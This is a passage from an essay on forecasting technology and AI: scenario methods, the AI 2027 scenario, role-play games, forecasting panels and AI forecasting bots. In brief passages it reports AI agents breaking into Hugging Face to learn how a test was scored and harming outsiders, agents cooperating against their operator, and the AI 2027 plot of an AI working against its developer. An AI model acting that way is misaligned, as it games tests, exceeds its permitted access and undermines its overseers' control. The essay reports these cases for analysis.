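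The contraceptive pill is his clearest example. When it arrived in the Netherlands, religious authorities warned that it would undermine sexual morality. The pill did help change sexual morality, but many people now regard the change as an improvement. An assessor in 1960 could have predicted the effect correctly but judged it in a way that most of their grandchildren would reject.

Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink (2009) argue in *Exploring Techno-Moral Change* that the pill helped Western women claim sexual autonomy because people there already valued autonomy, and that in a patriarchal society it could have made women's subjection worse. Van de Poel and his co-authors think such accounts overlook that new technologies are disruptive partly because they make people unsure what is right. They draw on the histories of the pill, the early pregnancy test and brain death. If they are right,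 a scenario should include a period when people are unsure, as well as the old and new opinions.

### The techno-ethical scenario method

In *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (2010), Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding turned these ideas into a method for writing scenarios and applied it to medical experiments that use nanotechnology on people. Their 2009 case, about an imaginary pill that lets people eat all they want without gaining weight, is easier to follow.

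The first step is to describe the moral views people hold before the technology arrives. Swierstra and colleagues found two rival views of obesity in the Netherlands in 2009. One held that obesity showed a weak will and that individuals had a duty to control themselves. The other, popular among policymakers and scientists, held that unhealthy surroundings caused obesity and that the state should change them.

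The second step is to generate controversies. Swierstra and Arie Rip had found that people make much the same arguments about every new and emerging science and technology (NEST). Critics of a promised benefit, for instance, ask whether it is plausible, whether side effects will outweigh it, whether there is a better way to achieve it, and whether it is really a benefit. Writers can adapt each argument to the new case.

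| Kind of argument | What the pill's supporters could argue | What its critics could argue |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | It cures obesity and saves public money | The people who most need it can't afford it |
| Rights | Adults may take a drug that harms nobody else | People have a prior right to healthy surroundings |
| Justice | Growing sales will lower the price for everyone | The poor will wait for years unless the state helps |
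| The good life | Medicine frees people from the whims of their bodies | A healthy weight means less if people can buy it |
| Moral change | People will soon get used to it | It is a step towards moral decay |

The third step is to judge how the controversy might end. Society may adapt the technology to its morals, its morals to the technology, or some of each. Swierstra and colleagues suggest two tests of plausibility, the first of which is how durable the relevant norms are. Abstract principles such as autonomy change slowly and have survived for centuries in very different settings. The rules that institutions derive from them, such as informed consent in medicine, change faster, and answers to particular questions, such as whether to ask a ten-year-old for consent, change fastest. An ending that fits the durable principles is more plausible than one that requires people to abandon them.

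The second test is what the technology makes easy or difficult. People seldom accept a duty that they can't reasonably fulfil, so a new ability can create new duties. Old duties may fade once they seem needlessly hard. In the scenario, doctors first prescribe the pill to a few patients whom nothing else has helped. Others then argue that their condition is essentially the same, and internet sales make the limits impossible to enforce. Eventually people see self-control as a quaint form of masochism and lose interest in policies for healthier surroundings. Swierstra and colleagues call this ending "the liberation of fun" and acknowledge that others are possible.

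Effective weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic have since provided a partial test of the scenario. In *Ozempic, Coerced Weight-Loss, and Threats to Rationality*, Freeman and Emerick report that use of these drugs among patients without diabetes rose 700 per cent in four years. In November 2025, the US government announced lower prices and coverage by Medicare, its insurance programme for older people. The spread beyond the first group of patients and the argument over who should pay both resemble the scenario. The moral change it predicted has not happened, at least in the United States, where people in recent experiments gave less credit for losing 50 pounds with Ozempic than through diet and exercise. The predicted celebration of pleasure also depended on a drug that freed people to feast, whereas the real drugs reduce appetite.

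Floridi and Strait warn that because the method relies on past controversies, writers may miss new concerns, particularly about technologies with few precedents. This is a weakness for frontier AI. The standard arguments include the sorcerer's apprentice, who releases powers he can't control, but that image doesn't explain how an AI system might escape control. Floridi and Strait also describe the method as a search for the single most likely scenario, whereas Swierstra and colleagues say a full study would develop several.

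If moral standards may change, a team has to decide which ones to use when judging a scenario. Swierstra and colleagues argue against automatically siding with either present or future morals. Our descendants may have learned something, but they will also have grown used to the technology, and some will profit from it. People today can still choose between alternatives that may later disappear. A team can therefore judge each scenario twice, by present standards and by those of the people in it, and discuss the differences.

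### DeepMind's study of AI assistants

In April 2024, Google DeepMind published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), the result of what it called one of its largest ethics foresight projects. The paper examines AI agents that communicate in ordinary language and plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user. It has 57 authors (Hendrix, 2024, *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*). Most worked at Google, and the others came from universities including Oxford, Edinburgh and Delft, and from a think tank at Georgetown University.

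The study's chapters consider a widening circle of affected people. The early chapters define the technology and its likely uses, then examine safety, misuse and whose values an assistant should follow. The next chapters cover a single user's relationship with an assistant, including manipulation, trust, privacy and emotional dependence. The last chapters consider a society full of assistants, covering cooperation, unequal access, misinformation, jobs and the environment. The study is therefore a survey of issues with short illustrations, and has no timeline or connected plot.

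By late 2026 there was enough experience with agents to compare with four of its anticipations.

**Misunderstood instructions.** Gabriel and colleagues expected accidents in which an assistant pursues a badly specified goal. One of them, the philosopher Shannon Vallor, gave Hendrix the example of an assistant that is asked for a quiet restaurant and empties one by making 50 fake bookings. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, mainly to learn how a test was scored, made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale, harming outsiders while pursuing a legitimate task. However, the study treats cyberattacks mainly as misuse, and no human directed this one.

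**Agents in large numbers.** In the company's announcement of the study, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) imagined thousands of assistants crashing a booking system by trying to use it at once, and presented cooperation between assistants as the remedy. Traffic from agents did bring down a server at OpenAI in 2026, but the greater danger came from agents that cooperated very well with each other, against their operator's wishes.

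The study warned that unequal access to assistants could give some people abilities that others lack. In Google DeepMind's 2026 simulated discussions, some companies' models had more influence than others, which shows how such an advantage could arise but not how common it is.

**Gaps in testing.** Gabriel and colleagues argued that developers test models too much in isolation and should also study groups of agents and their surroundings. This was probably the most useful point they anticipated. OpenAI found that the same model behaved much more safely with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, which supports their argument.

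This is a good record of anticipating kinds of problem, but the study gave few dates that could prove wrong and covered so many issues that some were bound to come up. Google was also building the technology its ethicists were studying. A month after publication, the company's chief executive presented agents as central to its plans. By March 2025, Google had introduced several products that could act for a user, according to Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants* (2025).

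### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit, took almost the opposite approach in April 2025. Its scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, tells one story in great detail. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own AI research, while China tries to catch up and steals one of OpenBrain's models. By autumn 2027, the company has evidence that its best system is working against it, and a committee has to decide whether to continue. The story has two endings. In one, the company races on, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control, but a handful of people end up with enormous power.

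The team wrote the first few months of the scenario, asked what would probably follow, and continued this way to the end. Then they discarded the draft and started again. They added the more hopeful ending afterwards. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people, and published separate forecasts to support the main steps.

Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that most of the qualitative predictions were on course, but that measurable progress had been roughly 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. For example, the scenario had coding agents scoring 85 per cent by mid-2025 on a standard test of repairing real software, and the best scored about 75 per cent. They deserve credit for publishing these errors, but they graded themselves, and only on the opening months, whereas the scenario's most dramatic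 claims concern 2027.

The most detailed outside criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes as titotal and who examined the mathematics of the model behind the scenario's dates. In one version of the model, each doubling in the length of task that AI can do takes less time than the last, so task length shoots upwards within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. The AI Futures Project accepted some of the criticisms and later published a new model.

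People also disagree about whether so much detail helps. AI 2027 argues that writing a complete story brings up questions and connections that would otherwise be missed. Detail certainly makes errors easier to find, since "85 per cent by mid-2025" is easier to check than "rapid progress". The objection is that each added detail often makes a story more convincing while making it less probable, just as an impact pathway becomes less probable with each added link.

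The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the effect in 1982 with professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, though an invasion followed by a suspension can't be more probable than a suspension alone.

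*AI 2027* is open to the same misreading. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for the key developments was 2028, but the title gives only 2027. The scenario's detail helps readers who check each step, but it misleads those who come away with a single date. The best protection is an equally detailed scenario by people who expect something different. The AI Futures Project invited others to write such scenarios, but none has become nearly as well known.

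### Role-play exercises

A lone writer decides what everyone in a scenario does, and may make governments or rival companies more cooperative than they would be. In a role-play exercise, different people make those decisions. Intelligence Rising, one of the best-known of these exercises, began as an AI strategy game at the University of Cambridge. *Futures and foresight*, a page from the Cambridge research programme AI:FAR, describes the game as a way to explore AI's effects on society and world politics through the interactions of companies, governments and civil society.

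Small teams play leading AI companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. Each turn, they choose which technologies to develop, negotiate with each other, and take public or secret actions. Facilitators then decide what happens, partly by rolling dice, and describe the new situation. A company team might find that it has a powerful new system but unfinished safety research, and that a rival is a turn behind.

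In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. In these games, races between teams made the situation unstable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. The security of AI systems mattered greatly, and unexpected crises could change a game's direction.

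These patterns are interesting, but they are weak evidence about the real world. The people who designed and ran the game reported them, and its rules may produce some of them. For example, if the rules give a large advantage to the first team to build a powerful system, players will race regardless of what real governments would do. The facilitators also didn't compare players with people who had spent the same time reading or debating, so nobody knows whether playing leads to better decisions.

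Evidence from outside AI is somewhat better. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green gave people disguised descriptions of real conflicts, such as strikes and takeover battles, and asked how each had ended. When students acted out the conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones about 60 per cent of the time. Game theorists and people who just gave their opinion were right about 30 per cent of the time, little better than chance. But Green's students had a short list of possible endings and a conflict that was already under way, whereas the designers of a game about future AI have to invent both the technology and the choices.

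### Building three contrasting scenarios

The team with the software agent can build its own scenarios in a few days.

1. Choose a decision. Here it is who should get the agent first, and when.
2. List the uncertainties that matter to the decision and that the team doesn't control. The most important are when a rival will have a similar agent, and how carefully people will check its repairs.
3. Combine them into three different situations, and write each one forwards from today. At every step, name who acts and why.
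4. Use the standard arguments to write the public dispute in each scenario, and ask which moral standard might change.
5. Try the current plan in all three, and name a signpost for each, meaning an observable event that would show that this future is arriving.

| | Defenders get ahead | A rival publishes | A repair goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main events** | Maintainers use the agent for a year before criminals have anything similar | After three months a rival releases its model's weights, and criminals attack old hospital equipment | Thousands of firms install a faulty repair, and card payments stop for a day |
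| **Public dispute** | Should volunteers have to do so much extra work? | Should the laboratory have warned hospitals sooner? | Who is responsible for a repair that nobody read? |
| **Standard that may change** | Publishing software without an agent's check comes to count as negligent | Keeping a flaw secret for months comes to seem reckless | People expect a named person to answer for every repair |
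| **Signpost** | Insurers ask for proof of a check | A published model matches the agent on a public test | Maintainers accept most repairs within minutes |

Early access for maintainers helps in the first two scenarios but spreads the damage in the third. The team could therefore keep early access but ask large users to try each repair on a few machines first, and make every repair easy to undo. The team would probably have missed this risk if it had written scenarios only about attackers.

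The team can then test the scenarios in an afternoon's role play. A hospital technician, a maintainer, an insurer and someone from another laboratory take roles close to their own jobs, and a security researcher plays the criminals. Each of the three turns represents six months, and the players write down their reasons before announcing what they do. If the person playing the rival publishes in the first turn, the team should ask why, and may need to rewrite the second scenario. It shouldn't treat how often something happens in these games as an estimate of its probability.

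A set of scenarios is poor if it consists of a good future, a bad one and one in between, because readers tend to take the middle one as the forecast. It is also poor if all the scenarios depend on the same assumption, such as the laboratory staying ahead of its rivals, or if the team would do the same thing in each. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, adds that scenarios often rest on technologists' judgements, treat moral questions haphazardly, describe societies in which nobody disagrees, and assume that moral beliefs will not change. A quick check for the last two faults is to look in each scenario for a character who objects to what is happening and another who has changed their mind.

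## Attaching probabilities to distant outcomes

Scenarios can show a research team what to prepare for, but the team also needs rough probabilities to decide how much to spend on each preparation. To estimate them, it first turns each worry or hope into a question that events can settle.

### Writing the question

Such a question has a date, a threshold and a source. "Will AI make cyberattacks worse?" has none of these, and two people who both answer "probably" may expect quite different things. The team with the software agent could ask this instead:

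> Will attackers use software flaws found by an AI agent to cause at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in one campaign before the end of 2029? The answer is yes if, by the end of 2030, the cybersecurity agency of the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union reports that this happened, and no otherwise.

Under this wording, an attack counts as a "no" if nobody establishes its cause. The team is therefore forecasting a published finding, which is somewhat less likely than an attack.

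Researchers should attach probabilities to the benefits they hope for, as well as to the harms. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether a new charitable project would halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. An AI forecasting system put the chance at 7 per cent, with the caveat that the country has no routine nationwide count of colds, so a real halving might be impossible to confirm. A human superforecaster said 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how she read the question. The "rate" could mean the number of colds or the number of people who catch one. If people who each catch three colds a year caught only one, they would have two-thirds fewer colds, but the number of people catching a cold wouldn't change.

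Forecasting questions are harder to write when nobody measures the outcome directly. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked forecasters whether AI would greatly speed up AI research. Specifically, they asked for the probability that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress in "effective compute", which is how many times more computing power the developers of an older model would have needed to match a newer one with their old algorithms. If the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms were twice as efficient, effective compute grew fourfold. A hypothetical panel of experts would judge when two models were equally good. Despite these definitions, METR found signs that some forecasters had understood the terms differently.

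Precise wording can also exclude events that matter. In mid-2026 the institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. A team can catch some of these problems by imagining several near misses and deciding in advance which of them count.

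The answer format also affects people's estimates, especially of small probabilities. When the institute asked people in a 2023 survey for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. The median was 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as being struck by lightning. A team that asks about rare disasters should try both formats and distrust the estimates if the results differ this much.

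### Scoring the answers

Once events have settled some questions, the team can calculate a Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²]

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the team gave a 0.9 chance that a rival would publish a similar agent within a year, and a rival did. It also gave a 0.6 chance that insurers would ask for proof that an agent had checked a program, and a 0.2 chance of a new law on such agents, but neither happened. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, which average about 0.14. Lower is better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

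Forecasters do best under this rule by being honest. If someone believes that an event has probability q but states p, they should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). They can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when they state what they believe.

The Brier score is little help with rare catastrophes. If the true chance is 1 per cent, a forecaster who says 0.1 per cent underestimates the danger tenfold, but scores on average only 0.000081 worse per question than one who says 1 per cent. That difference is too small to detect with any realistic number of questions.

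### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if a stated event occurs, and it can be scored only if that event does occur. Its main use is to find out why people disagree. In the METR pilot, eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI gave a median 20 per cent chance to the threefold acceleration, while ten superforecasters gave 8 per cent. Both groups then forecast again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Their medians became 20.5 and 18 per cent, so a test of month-long projects would be a good way to narrow the disagreement. They would have learned little from success on an existing test with day-long tasks, since many of them already expected it.

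The groups' forecasts still differed widely for extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a doubling of world energy use in one year. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5 per cent and the experts' all above 18 per cent. The forecasts did not converge even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. The exact medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, whose answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, but the gap between the groups is too large to dismiss.

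Good conditions are hard to think of, and researchers have tried to collect them systematically. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers could inform the debate about AI risk.

People can easily mistake the difference between two conditional forecasts for the effect of the condition. A world in which AI advances quickly may also be richer or less regulated, and those differences would affect the outcome too. We can test only one of the two forecasts, because if progress is rapid, nobody will learn what would have happened had it been slow.

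### Splitting an outcome into links

A team can estimate a distant outcome by splitting it into links and making a conditional forecast for each. For an attack with the software agent, it might use three links from the impact pathway, with these invented numbers:

| Link | Low | Middle | High | Result if only this link varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent matches the best human specialists within two years | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3% to 9% |
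| Given that, outsiders get access without adequate safeguards | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4% to 9.6% |
| Given both, someone carries out a major attack | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5% to 15% |
| **Product** | **0.3%** | **6%** | **36%** | |

The middle estimate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 6 per cent. None of the low or high values is absurd, yet the product runs from 0.3 to 36 per cent, a factor of 120. Reporting only "6 per cent" would hide this range. The last column shows where more research would help most. The team knows least about what attackers would do, so a week with investigators of online crime may narrow the range more than another week forecasting the agent's abilities.

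The overall probability reaches the ends of its range only if all three links are low or all three are high, and how likely that is depends on whether the team's errors are correlated. Suppose the team considers the three values for each link equally likely. If its errors are unrelated, the overall probability is the product of the links' averages, 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 7.5 per cent. But fast progress may also leave less time for safeguards and give attackers easier targets. If the links are always all low, all middle or all high, the overall probability is the average of 0.3, 6 and 36 per cent, which is about 14 per cent. In both cases, multiplying the middle values gives too low a figure, 6 per cent.

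As with voice fraud, other routes to the same harm raise the total probability above 6 per cent. A government might build its own agent and lose control of it, or agents might attack outsiders without anyone telling them to, as they did at Hugging Face. If the team gives these two routes 4 and 3 per cent respectively, and the three routes are independent, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (0.94 × 0.96 × 0.97), or about 12.5 per cent. Nobody can list every route, so the team should add an allowance for the ones it has missed.

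Omitted routes distort estimates of benefits as well. The AI system that estimated a 7 per cent chance of halving colds treated the goal as a chain of requirements: the biology, the project's timetable and budget, public willingness to use the treatments, and the ability to measure the result. It then wrote that success would be very hard "without transformative AI acceleration". Such acceleration is a route the chain omits, and it may be the most important one for anyone assessing AI research.

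An assessor can also make an outcome look as improbable as they like by adding links to the chain. To check for this, they can ask someone who hasn't seen the links to estimate the outcome directly. If that person's estimate is 30 per cent and the product of the links' probabilities is 6 per cent, the assessor should find out why they differ before reporting either number. The team could then write that it puts the probability of a major attack by this route at roughly 6 per cent, that reasonable assumptions give anything from under 1 to over 30 per cent, and that other routes might double the total.

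### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest regular source of such estimates is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025 and plans to continue until 2028. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public debates about AI are full of bold claims but rarely lead to forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong.

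At its launch, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, according to *Introducing LEAP*. It also had 60 superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier geopolitical tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute reweights to represent the United States. Each month the panellists answer a new set of questions and explain their reasoning, which came to 1.7 million words over the first three rounds. The repeated rounds let the institute track how opinions change and, eventually, see whose forecasts were right.

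The institute recruited experts from several professions. Individual experts disagreed widely, but their profession explained little of the disagreement. When the institute compared the four groups of experts on its early questions about AI progress, only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, not many more than chance would produce.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round held in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. The experts thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies a chance of about 31 per cent by then. Panellists most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical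 infrastructure or from cyberattacks, both of which are on the software team's list.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of a global catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, conditional on different scenarios for AI progress. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute used the same scenarios in a June and July round on benefits, described in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

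| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

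The experts associate rapid progress with five times the risk of catastrophe by 2100 and with more than a million fewer deaths a year from three diseases. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe. Many doubted that drugs discovered by AI would help much soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. Some thought AI might reduce deaths mainly by reducing poverty.

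Other expected gains were uneven. If AI progressed rapidly, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 per cent a year in 2050, compared with about 2 per cent recently, but expected growth in developing economies to stay close to the 6 per cent they averaged in the 2000s. Average life satisfaction on a worldwide survey scale from 0 to 10 was 5.44 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI progressed. Panellists noted that the financial crisis of 2008 and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely changed the average either. This may mean that people adapt to almost anything, or that the scale is poor at detecting what AI would change. A team that hopes its research will make people happier would need a better measure to find out whether it does.

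Surveys can produce very different probabilities because they set different thresholds for a catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a study in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1 per cent, even with rapid AI progress. But LEAP counts only events that kill more than 800 million people, while the other study counts those that cause a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. The panels also differed, so the thresholds may not explain the whole gap.

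### A share reported as a probability

Combining LEAP's conditional forecasts into one number requires the probability of each scenario. If rapid progress had a 40 per cent chance and slow progress 60 per cent, the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2, or 5.2 per cent. The real calculation would also include a moderate scenario. The panel's first results, published in November 2025, appeared to supply one of these probabilities. According to the report and the institute's announcement, the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance.

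The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that this is a prediction about a vote. An expected vote share is different from the probability of winning, since a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote may be 90 per cent sure that the candidate will win.

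People with different beliefs can give the same answer when asked what share of a panel will choose "rapid" to describe progress. Suppose one expert thinks rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance, and expects 80 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 per cent if it doesn't. That expert's answer is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10, or 24 per cent. Another expert gives rapid progress only a 10 per cent chance but trusts the panel less, expecting 60 per cent to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent if it doesn't. That expert's answer is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20, which is also 24 per cent.

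The physicist titotal, who had earlier criticised the model behind *AI 2027*, raised the objection with the institute. By early December the institute had corrected the report and its announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute worded the question indirectly so that it could be scored, since anyone can count the panel's votes even if people in 2030 disagree about which scenario came true. But at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so the correction doesn't make the 23 per cent figure fully reliable. It would have been better to ask for each person's own probability and the expected vote in separate questions.

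The mistake affected one of 18 questions and leaves most of LEAP's results intact, but it makes the 23 per cent unsuitable for weighting the panel's later forecasts. The weights would have shifted since then anyway. As *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) points out, AI rarely finds new solutions to hard problems in the slow scenario, but by August 2026 it was solving important open problems in mathematics.

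### AI forecasters

Human panels are slow and expensive. An AI forecasting system is a language model with added software that makes it search for evidence, break the question into parts, produce several estimates and combine them. The forecast about colds cost Alexander $8, took five minutes and cited 212 sources. A second system gave 8.8 per cent, close to the first system's 7 per cent.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI forecasting bots with its best human forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It combines the forecasts of the top ten bots into one team forecast, does the same for ten professionals, and scores the bot team against the human team. A negative score means the bots did worse.

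| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from chance. Wilson (2026) adds in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring.

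ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. A system from Cassi AI ranked slightly higher on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. AI systems' earlier successes had come on questions about data series such as share prices, for which a computer can easily look up decades of figures.

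Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disputed the result. In *Not So Fast*, it objected that the institute was comparing answers people gave in 2024 with those of AI systems that keep improving. The superforecasters had answered different questions from the AI systems, so the institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty. In an earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the company also complained that the superforecasters had worked under severe time pressure and without the teams that usually improve their accuracy. Some AI systems had also copied the market prices they were shown. GPT-4.5, an older model, submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions.

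These are fair criticisms of ForecastBench, and the institute acknowledged that its human baseline was old and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. They matter less for the Metaculus results, where people and bots answer the same new questions. Overall, the evidence suggests that the best AI systems had improved very quickly and were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-term questions by late 2026.

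### From short questions to distant ones

The spring tournament's questions all resolved between January and May 2026. A typical one concerned how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but most of those resolved so far had short horizons. No person or model has a long record of forecasts made decades in advance.

Habits that work over three months may also fail over thirty years. Metaculus instructs the bots it runs itself to give extra weight to the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sound advice for short questions. But suppose a major upheaval has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any three months, and a forecaster always says 0.5 per cent. The mistake adds only 0.000225 to the average Brier score, too little to notice in a tournament with a few hundred questions. Over 25 years,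 if the quarters are independent, a 2 per cent chance each quarter gives an 87 per cent chance of at least one upheaval, while a 0.5 per cent chance gives 39 per cent.

Distant questions about new technology also lack much of what AI forecasters use, such as long data series, similar past events and market prices. Two systems may then agree because they read the same sources and reason in the same way. Alexander asked his two systems for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China that would slow AI and use cryptography to check data centres. Their estimates were 1 and 2.2 per cent. He supports such a treaty and rejected the estimates because, he argued, the question was unlike those on which the systems had done well. He admitted that this looked bad. His argument is reasonable, but it doesn't justify raising the estimates rather than lowering them.

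The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Their short-term accuracy therefore doesn't show which group to believe when their estimates of an extreme event differ by a factor of 36 or more, as they did in the METR pilot.

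A team can still use AI forecasters for the parts of a distant question that will be settled soon. The software team could ask every month whether a published model will match its agent on a public test by the following summer, or whether insurers will begin asking for proof of a check. The team will soon learn whether those forecasts were right and can update the links in its chain. It can also ask about many variations, such as how the risk would change if hospitals installed repairs twice as fast. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks detailed answers of this kind could make probabilistic forecasting a tool for everyone.

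People should still check the forecasting questions. When Good Judgment tried using AI to write questions on complex topics, the drafts relied on data that didn't exist and had ambiguous rules for deciding the answer. Such faults in a question about 2050 could go unnoticed for 24 years.

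## How forecasts about unbuilt capabilities have turned out, and why they miss

We can now check enough forecasts about AI against what happened to give a partial record of their accuracy. Most of that record concerns capabilities, because anyone can look up a test score. Much less of it covers the benefits and harms that a research team ultimately wants to know about.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. It asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

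Participants had badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
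| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. But four questions are too few to rank the groups, especially since the surprisingly rapid improvement of language models probably explains all four outcomes.

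The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

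Across the settled questions, individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but they were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The institute points out that many questions suited these assumptions because they concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median was no more accurate than extending the trend. A research team would do well to work out the trend first, and then ask its experts for reasons to depart from it.

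### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Most later forecasters still expected too little progress, even though they had seen ChatGPT and its successors. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP panel member, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had missed by the most, that AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The table combines some of his comparisons with results from two LEAP surveys, which the institute describes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

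| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
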